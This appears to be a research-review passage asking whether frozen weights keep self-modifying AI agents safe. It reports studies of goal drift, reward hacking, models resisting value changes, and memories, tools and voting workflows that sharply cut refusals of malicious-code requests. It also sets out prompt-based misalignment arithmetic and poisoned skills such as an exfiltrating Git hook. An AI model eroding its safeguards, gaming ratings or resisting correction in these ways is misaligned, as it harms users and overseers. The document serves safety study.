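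*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) argues that, across the industry, training has taken over much of what scaffolds used to supply. In 2022, for example, developers had to prompt a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. According to McAteer, engineers delete the parts of the scaffold that models no longer need. The essay relies on the history of a few products, so it supports a general trend better than any estimate of how much moves from scaffold to weights.

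A lesson is harder to remove once it has been trained into a model's weights. The shop's developer can delete the note that tells the agent to skip slow security tests. But if the provider has since trained a new model on hundreds of runs in which the agent skipped them, the agent may keep skipping them even without the note. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the model as a slower but more stable way to consolidate experience than changes to the scaffold. That stability is a disadvantage if the agent has learned a mistake.

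The weights change between versions, so an auditor could check every version from release to retirement and find no change. Each new version may carry forward the changes the previous agent made to its scaffold.

### What a system-wide freeze would have to cover

An agent's results can depend on the output of several models, and freezing the agent's own weights guarantees only that one of them stays the same. The whole system is frozen only if no model joins it or changes after the developer has tested the system.

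| Condition | What the developer must fix | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named versions | The exact version of every model, including judges and fallbacks | A provider changes or withdraws a version |
| Permitted calls | A list of allowed models, enforced outside the scaffold | The agent reaches a model through a website or another program |
| Training compute | Which programs may create or change weights | A small training run looks like ordinary use |
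| Data flows | Where the records go and who may train on them | Records leave through ordinary outputs, such as published code |

A cap on the amount of computation would not enforce the condition on training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 tokens, ten times over, therefore takes

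6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 20,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The same model uses that much to process 60,000 tokens, which an agent can easily do in one long task, so a compute budget large enough for normal work leaves room for small training runs. Legal thresholds based on training compute, which a later section covers, concern far larger amounts. The developer would have to control which programs run, which files they can write and how much computation they use.

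The developer also has to decide what counts as a model. In SIA, scaffold edits alone produced a statistical classifier that learned from labelled cases. A rule against all training would forbid that classifier and a simple program that learns to forecast the shop's sales. Exempting small models would allow such programs, but the freeze would no longer cover all learning.

The condition on data flows could allow the developer to train on the agent's records, as long as the new model stays out of M_t until someone has tested it with the current scaffold. The freeze would then be a rule about when to repeat the safety tests, which is easier to accept than a promise never to train on those records.

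### Is this just access control?

A defender of freezing could reply that these are ordinary access restrictions. Companies already limit which services a program can call, who can write to a file and where customer data may go. They could use the same kinds of limits to stop an agent from renting a graphics chip, without a new theory of AI safety.

That argument is largely right, and it implies that most of the protection comes from the restrictions. They also keep W frozen, because no program has permission to overwrite it. An agent with frozen weights, an open network connection and enough credit to call any commercial model would pass a test for frozen weights. An agent that may fine-tune its own small model every night but can't reach any other model would fail, even though it has access to far less capability.

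Freezing W still helps once the restrictions are in place, because one fewer part can change. A developer who holds the file can confirm that it hasn't changed by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. A developer who rents the model has to rely on the provider's word.

The restrictions can also make an agent much less useful. Most of the gain in Evo-Bench came from search tasks, which required web tools, and a connection that lets an agent search the web may also let it reach other models. A developer can keep a list of allowed and blocked sites, but has to update it as new services appear. If an agent needs the open web, the developer may be unable to guarantee a system-wide freeze.

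## Where an agent's goals sit when its weights are fixed

Freezing the weights of every model an agent can reach preserves the agent's goals if training put them in the weights. If the goals are instead in a file the agent can edit, they can change quickly, so the developer may still not know what the agent will be working towards next month.

It helps to define goals by behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their goal-drift study *Technical Report*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a system as if it had goals can help us predict what it does. This requires no claim about what happens inside the system. A goal is then a lasting pattern in the agent's actions, which a change to either the weights W or the scaffold C can alter. Whether freezing W protects the agent's goals depends on how far that pattern can move when only C changes.

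### Trained tendencies and written goals

On one view, an agent's goals are tendencies that training left in the model. The web shop's agent might refuse to write fake customer reviews even though none of its instructions mention reviews. That habit would come from post-training, the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and decline harmful requests, and it would be present in every run. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that post-training often influences today's agents more than their edits to their own instructions do, so a line of text usually can't override a deeply trained safety habit.

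On the other view, the goal that matters is the one written in the scaffold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, defend a hopeful version of this view. In the agents they describe, files of ordinary sentences play the roles of beliefs, desires and plans, and the model uses them to work out what to do. One example is the residents of Smallville, a simulated town, who each start with a written backstory that includes their goals. The scaffold records what each resident observes, and the model writes a plan for each day from the most important memories. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the neighbours for votes. With the same model and a different backstory, Sam would presumably have done something else.

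Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are safer because people can state a goal in words instead of encoding it in a reward function. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the brick over instead. A developer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on top. People can also read the agent's goals and plans, and stop it if they find something dangerous.

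To illustrate how much this could matter, they start from an existing estimate that humanity would have about a 10% chance of catastrophically losing control of human-level AI. Their argument lowers it to 1.9% with modest adjustments and to 0.05% with larger ones. They chose the size of the adjustments, so the figures reflect their confidence rather than a measurement.

They also argue directly from frozen weights. Suppose the model inside an agent had developed its own aims and wanted to pursue them over several weeks. Running the agent doesn't update the weights, so the model would have to store its plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

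This is a good argument about plans that depend on memory, but a model can act consistently without any memory. If training left it with a tendency to recommend its developer's products, it will recommend them in every run, with nothing suspicious in the notes file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assume that the model has no information about how the agent works, which is false for an agent that reads and edits its own source code.

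A list headed "goals" only acts as a list of goals because some code passes it to the model in that role. An agent that can edit this code could load a different file, or only the first three lines, without changing the list that people see. If the goals are in plain text, the agent can also rewrite them as easily as people can inspect and correct them.

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) describes how the two views can both be partly right. Training may give a model a lasting commitment to being helpful and harmless to people. If the agent later concludes that some AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion, the same commitment will lead to different actions. In the web shop, the agent might have a trained habit of protecting customers' data. A note that accounts unused for two years "are not customers any more" would leave the habit intact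 but remove thousands of people from its protection.

Herd thinks it would be hard to block such changes without also blocking useful learning, since both consist of new beliefs about the world. That seems right, because a filter that looks for edits to goals would pass the note about old accounts, which reads like a fact about the database. But the argument shows only that such changes could happen. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed long-term memory the argument requires, and relied on unverified anecdotes about chatbots. Herd suggested testing the argument by giving agents existing memory systems and letting them form beliefs in simulated environments.

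### The arithmetic of bringing out a rare behaviour

How strongly can text alone change what a frozen model does? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the model gives a positive probability. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

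P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. Good training makes α very small. When the model reads a prompt s, the balance shifts towards whichever source was more likely to produce s. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad source become

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that α is one in a million and that each token of the prompt provides 0.1 nats of evidence for the bad source. (A nat is a unit of evidence on a natural-logarithm scale, so 0.1 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105.) After n tokens, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(0.1n). They're even when

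n = ln(999,999) / 0.1 ≈ 138.

That's about a hundred words of English. The table repeats the calculation for other starting weights.

| Starting weight of the bad source | Tokens for even odds | Tokens for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 69 | 115 |
| One in a million | 138 | 184 |
| One in a billion | 207 | 253 |
| Zero | Never | Never |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 69 tokens to the prompt needed to elicit it, because the required length depends on the logarithm of α. Training that makes a behaviour rare therefore protects less against a prompt chosen to elicit it than the rarity suggests.

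The theorem itself measures length in sentences. It scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the bad source's average is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. If each sentence from the bad source provides at least β nats of evidence on average, there is a prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε. Choosing the best of n answers adds only ln(n)/β to this length. An instruction to behave well also helps to a limited extent, since the length needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

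Wolf and colleagues tested whether a prompt could misalign Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to be helpful and safe. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and gave text written by the copy to the original model. The original began to produce disagreeable statements after about three sentences of this text, close to their theoretical estimate. A default instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. In slides on the same work, they conclude that a long enough prompt can always misalign a model with frozen weights.

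Any model can be written as a mixture, but the theorem's "always" holds only if the two sources remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets. If they become more alike as the text continues, each new sentence provides less evidence, and the prompt may have to be much longer. The theorem also covers only the next sentence. Getting a model to write one hostile sentence is much easier than getting an agent to pursue a hostile project for a week while it keeps reading new files and test results. The proof also doesn't cover a separate program that blocks the agent's actions.

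For a self-modifying agent, the most important condition is where the text comes from. The prompts in the proof are samples from the bad source, and in the experiment, a specially trained model had to write them. Ordinary notes about databases and failing tests provide little evidence for either source, so a notes file doesn't become dangerous just because it passes 138 tokens. Wolf and colleagues also show that a model's own well-behaved replies make it harder to misalign later in a conversation, because they count as evidence for the good source.

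If the scaffold stores a record of what the agent has done and loads it at the start of every run, that record could reinforce careful or careless behaviour, depending on what it shows. For example, an agent whose log shows that it repeatedly skipped security tests would be more likely to skip them again.

### How a new objective gets into a scaffold

The most direct way to change an agent's goals without changing its weights is to rewrite the text that states them. Many agents have a character file that describes how they should behave, and the scaffold loads it into every conversation. Tallam compares such a file to a constitution. An agent that writes "be bold" in its character file can act differently in the next run. But a direct edit is also the easiest change to find.

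Summaries can change the goal without anyone editing it. A long task produces more text than the model can read at once, so the scaffold periodically asks the model to summarise its progress and continues from the summary. Suppose the shop's owner writes, "Clean up the duplicate orders, but ask me before deleting anything." Duplicate orders come up throughout the work, so every summary is likely to include them. The instruction to ask first matters only when the agent is about to delete something, and a summary written before then could easily omit it. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives 50 summaries is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

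Once the instruction is missing, later summaries can't restore it unless the scaffold goes back to the original message. The Smallville agents show a related risk. The model scores how important each memory is, and the scaffold uses those scores to decide what to load, so a constraint with a low score would stay in the file but have no effect. A developer can avoid much of this by using code that the agent can't edit to paste the owner's exact words into every call.

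The third way is selection. The improvement loops described earlier keep scaffold changes that the evaluator rewards, so the objective can change without anyone writing the new one down. The shop's agent may have an instruction to fix bugs properly while its loop keeps any scaffold edit that makes more tests pass. After a hundred rounds, the scaffold may still contain that instruction, along with many small edits that help the agent pass tests, such as one that leads it to make the narrowest change that satisfies them.

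This weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that language agents avoid badly specified rewards. They discuss a boat-racing program that went in circles hitting targets because it was rewarded with points for hitting them, and note that a developer could tell a language agent to win the race. That works for an agent whose scaffold stays fixed. A self-modifying agent that selects its edits by points has a numerical reward again, even if it is instructed to win.

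### Measuring drift under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested how well agents keep to a written goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, it received news and messages and then bought or sold shares. Some messages pressed it towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch. For example, an agent whose goal was to cut emissions might receive a complaint from an investor about poor returns.

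The main score compares investments under pressure with those in an undisturbed run. If φ_b is the share of the available money that went to goal-aligned companies in the undisturbed run, and φ_e is the share under pressure, then

drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

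When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding a few sentences to the scaffold that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and completely ignore the other one reduced drift significantly for every model and both goals, with no change to the weights. An agent that deleted those sentences to shorten its prompt would lose most of that protection.

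In a harder test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. The models were generally worse at undoing their earlier actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no new high-emission shares but failed to sell many of those it already had.

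To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with a meaningless block of text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. Then they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were copying patterns from their own history, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

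The most useful experiment for the question of where goals sit swapped the histories of two models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record of the profit phase than when it continued from its own. Sonnet's action score rose above zero when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record, which had never happened with its own. So the history affected the goal that a fixed model pursued. But a large gap between the models remained whichever history they shared, which means that the weights mattered a great deal too. (Most of the individual differences from swapping histories were again not significant.)

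These agents didn't edit their scaffolds, and all the drift happened within one continuous run. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Sonnet. The test still provides good evidence that an agent can drift from a written goal without any change to W, and that models differ widely in how easily they drift.

When asked at the end what goal they were following, the agents gave answers that largely matched their drift scores. In the hardest setting, Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named it in a large majority of runs. Asking an agent about its goal may therefore be a quick first check, though it would be less reliable if the agent's evaluator rewarded reassuring answers.

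### Restoring an old character file

Tallam became interested in the problem because of a personal agent that runs continuously, acts on the internet, and can edit its own character files. Tallam divides such an agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training, self-description, memory, and any later changes to the weights. Tallam worries that a reviewer may restore the self-description, which is easy to read, while memories formed under the altered version continue to affect the agent.

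Tallam tested this in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. The original character file called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and a second version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. With the second version in place, the agent received five messages from users who wanted speed, such as a team that "hates long analysis", and decided whether to store them. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the agent's advice from 1 to 7 on five tasks, including a suspicious payment and a possible data breach.

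| Character file | Stored memories | Decisive style | Match with the current file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The new file had raised the score for decisive style by 5.0 points. After Tallam restored the old file, 3.4 of those points (68%) remained.

The cause is less clear because the experiment has no condition in which the agent collected the same memories under the careful file. The users had asked for fast answers with few caveats, and an agent that remembered those requests might have scored 5.4 even if nobody had changed the character file. Following users' stated preferences isn't obviously drift, although a company might not want its agent to do so when handling a data breach. The experiment used one small model, five tasks and one judge, so the figure of 0.68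 shouldn't be applied to other agents.

Tallam wrote both character files and chose when to swap them, while the agent decided only what to store in memory. The experiment shows that memory can outlast a change of file, but not that an agent can choose a new character for itself.

Agents in public use raise the same question of authorship. In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, which also uses an editable character file, publicly attacked a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib. The attack alone doesn't show that the agent had rewritten its goals. Its operator could have given it an aggressive character, the agent could have added to the file, or the model might have reacted that way with any file. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need dated copies of the file that identify who made each edit, and would have to rerun the situation with the original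 text.

Frozen weights make it easier to undo a change. If W is the same and the developer restores all of C, including the memory, the agent is as likely to take any given action as it was before. Retraining would remove that guarantee unless the developer had kept the old weights. Tallam's experiment restored only one file, as a hurried operator might do in response to a complaint. Restoring everything would also discard any useful knowledge the agent had gained since the backup.

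### An automatic drift alarm

Comparing every new version with a trusted one by hand would be slow, so Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic measure in *SAHOO*. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12) of a system's outputs. They set an alarm threshold of 0.44 after trials on 18 tasks. Then they had the small model Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 other tasks for up to 20 rounds each.

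| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Sahoo and colleagues take the low index as evidence that the system improved without losing its alignment. But the procedure stopped work on a task when the index passed its threshold, which itself helps keep the average low. The index was also nearly the same for the group of tasks with 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, as for the two groups with none. A separate check of explicit rules caught the violations.

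The index measures how much outputs change, which doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Correcting a wrong answer may alter most of its text, while changing "ask before deleting" to "tell the owner after deleting" alters only a few words but removes the owner's chance to stop the deletion. The paper also gives incompatible figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, so its claims about stability need checking. The index might still be useful for choosing which versions a person should read first.

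### Tendencies that survive a change of prompt

Some evidence supports the view that goals sit in the weights. Arike and colleagues found that pressure on agents to abandon their goal worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which are common aims of post-training. An email explaining that higher profits would help pension funds moved the agents more than a blunt demand for profit did. Although the agents had an explicit goal in their prompts, their trained values still affected how easily they abandoned it. The researchers noticed this while building the test and did not measure it separately.

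Arike and colleagues also cite work by Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. Such a model might resist a scaffold edit that conflicts with the values it learned in training. Whether this is reassuring depends on what those values are.

Wolf and colleagues' formula is a reasonable way to combine the two views. The weights determine the starting odds of each kind of behaviour, and the scaffold supplies text that raises or lowers those odds. A well-trained model needs more contrary text before its behaviour changes, and a frozen model starts every run with the same odds. But the scaffold can supply more text in every run. The next section covers some experiments in which agents refuse fewer harmful requests as their memory grows.

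### The cost of preserving flaws

Freezing a model's weights preserves its bad tendencies along with its good ones. If a model complies with any request framed as a chance to be helpful, every agent built on it will have that weakness until someone changes the weights or works around it in the scaffold. A workaround may be enough for one narrow problem, but an agent that can edit its scaffold may later remove the workaround because it slows down ordinary tasks.

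Safety training may also make bad behaviour easier to trigger deliberately, even as it makes that behaviour rarer. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, each sentence of a misaligning prompt appeared to provide five times as much evidence in the safety-trained Llama model as in the version without that training. Wolf and colleagues present this trade-off as a conjecture, since their estimates come from fine-tuned substitutes for the bad source. Suppose that training reduces α from one in a thousand to one in a million, which doubles the prompt length needed for even odds. If the evidence per sentence also rises fivefold, the required length falls to two-fifths of what it was before training.

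Changing a model's weights could remove a flaw that freezing them would preserve. In their slides, Wolf and colleagues list weight changes and further prompting as possible remedies for a frozen model's vulnerability to misaligning prompts. Suppose the shop's agent runs on a model that sometimes uses passwords it finds in files unrelated to its task, and the provider later releases a version trained not to. If the developer stays with the old version for safety, the agent keeps the habit. Switching may remove it, but the developer would then have to retest the agent with its existing scaffold.

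## How accumulated memory, tools and workflows weaken safe behaviour

A model that refuses almost every harmful request when its developer first tests it may refuse far fewer after its scaffold has grown through use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution for harmful changes that are a side effect of an agent's self-improvement. They tested changes to memory, tools and workflow, which leave the weights frozen, and compared them with retraining.

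### Memories of ordinary coding work

Shao and colleagues ran one of their agents on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent worked on 50 software bugs and condensed its attempts into written strategies and lessons. The researchers then gave the same model 160 requests for malicious code, such as ransomware and spyware, with and without these notes in its input.

| | Without memory | With memory |
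|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Bugs fixed, out of the 50 | 46.0% | 60.0% |

In the remaining quarter of cases with memory, the model neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack. The notes also made the agent better at its job.

Notes about bugs can plausibly weaken refusals because they record how the agent got things done. Nobody asked for anything harmful during those three rounds, so the notes contain no examples of refusing. In Wolf and colleagues' formula, the scaffold starts every run with evidence that the agent does what it's asked.

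The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause. The prompt without memory said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memory also told it to use the strategies to help complete the current task. That instruction, or just the longer input, could explain some of the drop. The test requests also resemble ordinary programming tasks, which may make coding notes especially influential. But another model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed the same effect with a different memory system, and its refusal rate on the same requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

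Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran the missing control experiment on other agents by testing seven models whose memories came only from harmless web and household tasks. The share of harmful tasks that the agent carried out (the attack success rate) rose for every model on all three safety tests. On a test of harmful web browsing, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

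For five of the models, the researchers then replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In the browsing test, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time with memories that it updated as it worked, but 38% of the time with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 22% with memories and 17% with instructions. The content of the memories therefore mattered much more than their length. Loading more memories at once also made GPT-4o less safe, although each one was harmless.

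Some of this increase reflects better skills rather than weaker caution. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that most involved a stored routine for an action, such as lighting a fire in a household task. In others, the model had learned the right output format from memory, so it could now complete a harmful task it had previously failed. Formatting explained 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases on the household test, though usually less for other models.

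Stored lessons don't always influence an agent. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents often ignore or misuse condensed experience, even when their performance improves. So a reviewer can't tell how an agent will behave by reading its notes file.

### Copying whatever scored well

An agent can also learn from memory to put high ratings ahead of the interests of the people it serves. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the satisfaction scores those actions had received. In one service case, where refunds had earned high scores, the agent issued a refund to a customer who had asked only about the exchange policy. In a medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

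This is reward hacking without any training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) had already described a model that revised its social media posts using earlier results, which made them more engaging but also more toxic.

Shao and colleagues report that, in more than 60% of cases across the four roles, leading models did what had succeeded before, against the interests of users or the company. Without the memories, none of the models did so. The models differed a lot, with GPT-5 giving 14 unsafe responses in one run of 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving 39. Some models resisted more when the stakes were obvious. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, and explained that medical ethics had to override satisfaction scores.

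The researchers wrote these memories themselves, with three successes and three failures for each case. The service prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment therefore shows that models will follow a misleading record, but not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

A simulation of 100 customer conversations partly addresses this. Qwen2.5-72B gathered its own memories, and its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The simulation tested only one model, with ten test questions. The paper's appendix also includes a prompt under which the simulated customer gives high ratings only to agents that lie to make a sale. If the simulation used that prompt, its feedback rewarded misconduct by design.

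In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the same laboratory repeated the test with hand-written memories on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of the models were unsafe in at most one case out of ten without memory and in nine or ten with it. The sales results are harder to interpret, because the same ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any role, with or without memory. So the effect persists in most newer models, but it isn't inevitable, and a model's training can evidently make a difference.

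### When one harmful request leaves a habit behind

An agent that has carried out a harmful request may save the method and reuse it for a harmless request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control program Git. The hook sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the same hook.

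To measure this, the researchers alternated harmful and harmless tasks and let the agent write skills (saved procedures) from both. Then they deleted everything except the skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, loaded one during the new tasks in 19, and did harm during those tasks in 15. The average harm rate on the new tasks was 13.1%.

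The figure fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience was enough to reduce safety, but they measured whether agents carry out harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues measured whether agents do harm during harmless tasks. Together, the results suggest that ordinary work makes agents more likely to comply with harmful requests but rarely makes them cause harm unprompted.

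A little harmful experience can be enough to weaken safe behaviour. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, three harmful tasks raised the average harm rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

### Saved code runs without the model's judgement

The model reads written memories and skills and can decline to follow them, but a saved program runs without the model rereading its code. Suppose the web shop's agent writes a tool that unpacks archives from a trusted supplier. A month later, someone asks it to unpack an archive from a stranger. The model outputs only the names of the tool and the file, and the computer runs the saved code. If that code never checks where it puts the extracted files, a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine.

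A model's trained refusals can prevent a tool from running only when the model decides whether to call it, and at that point the model may see only a short description of the tool. If a timer or another program runs the tool, as Git does with its hooks, the model isn't involved and can't refuse. Freezing the weights preserves the model's caution, but that caution doesn't apply to code that runs without the model.

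Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to create a tool, and the second was similar but carried a security risk. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The saved tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of the second tasks. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by leaving out a check.

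The study doesn't compare these agents with ones that write fresh code for the second task. Models often write insecure code anyway, so it's unclear how much saving the code increases the risk. The prompt, which promised $1,000,000 for a correct solution, may also have encouraged haste. In the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested, the unsafe rate ranged from 24% to 56%. They report a rate of zero before self-improvement, but their measure counts only failures that involve a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools automatically scores zero.

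Agents can also adopt tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues created 371 test cases by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to package each copy as a tool. The highest refusal rate for any model was 7.3%. However, the researchers told the models to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference, so the models had little reason to look for malicious code.

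When the researchers told the models to refuse unsafe projects, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. Newer models responded even more unevenly to a security reminder.

| Model | Malicious projects accepted | With a security reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.2% | 86.8% |

The top two models in the table could apparently recognise most of the malicious code but didn't check for it until someone asked them to. Every project in the test was malicious, though, so a model that flagged every project would also score well.

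### A voting step that removed refusals

Changing the order of model calls can also reduce refusals, even if no instruction mentions safety. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which searches for better workflows, to improve Qwen2.5-72B's results on short programming problems. The initial workflow used one call to write an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow wrote three drafts independently and used another call to choose the most consistent one.

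Accuracy on the programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On the 160 requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The researchers found that the choosing step could favour more detailed but more harmful drafts. In one example, it chose a draft that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

A short calculation suggests how this could remove refusals. Suppose that each draft is a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three refuse is

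3 × 0.363² × 0.637 + 0.363³ ≈ 30%,

and the chance that all three refuse is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. A true majority vote would therefore have kept the refusal rate near 30%. The measured 5.6% is close to what we would expect if the choosing step picked any attempt at the task over a refusal. Drafts from one model are rarely independent, and the new workflow's instructions may also have had an effect, so this is only a plausible explanation.

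The result comes from one search with one older model that already complied with most of the harmful requests. It shows that a harmless-looking workflow can greatly reduce refusals, but it doesn't show how often automatic searches produce such workflows.

### Retraining and attempted remedies

Freezing the weights would be a better safeguard if retraining were much more dangerous than changing the scaffold. Shao and colleagues found that retraining also reduced safety. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model refused 0.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 31.3%, although its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The experiments used different models, so we can't tell from them whether retraining or changing the scaffold is worse.

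The researchers tried simple remedies. They told the agent to treat the notes in its memory as references and make its own decision, and they told the workflow step that chooses an answer to avoid unsafe ones. They also gave the retrained model some additional safety training.

| Measure | At the start | After self-improvement | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, coding memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
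| Unsafe responses, four roles | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Refusals, workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Safe responses, retrained 7B model | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

None of these remedies restored the starting level. The warning about coding memories didn't reduce the number of bugs fixed, so it's still worth including. Liu and colleagues found that similar warnings worked inconsistently on newer models. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service.

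Storing examples of refusals also helps. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it largely prevented the rise in attack success but made agents complete fewer harmless tasks. Mao and colleagues got better results by checking each skill when the agent wrote it and again when a later task loaded it. Harm on new tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of those tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that tested whether repaired skills still worked kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

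### Selecting for safety

The same kind of search can make an agent safer if safety counts towards the score. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for five models in three settings: file management, finance and telecom customer service. A separate AI system wrote both the safety instructions and the code that enforces them, while the tested model's weights stayed frozen.

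Direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, succeeded 50.9% of the time without the new scaffolds and 12.6% with them. The success rate of indirect attacks, in which a file or web page contains hidden instructions, fell from 40.4% to 7.4%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 83.1% to 79.8%. These figures come from tasks that the search hadn't used.

Much of the protection came from checking actions instead of relying on the model to notice an attack. In one finance task, hidden text turned an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell them. The scaffold never detected the text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

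Li and colleagues often summarise a scaffold's performance as task success minus attack success. Applying that formula to Shao and colleagues' results shows how much the selection rule matters.

| Change | Task success | Attack success | Task success minus attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding memory | 46.0 → 60.0 | 0.6 → 20.6 | 45.4 → 39.4 |
| Workflow | 81.6 → 93.3 | 54.4 → 83.1 | 27.2 → 10.2 |

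A loop that selected only for task success would keep both changes, while one that used the combined score would reject them. If the combined score counted attack success half as much, the coding memory would raise the score from 45.7 to 49.7, and the loop would keep it.

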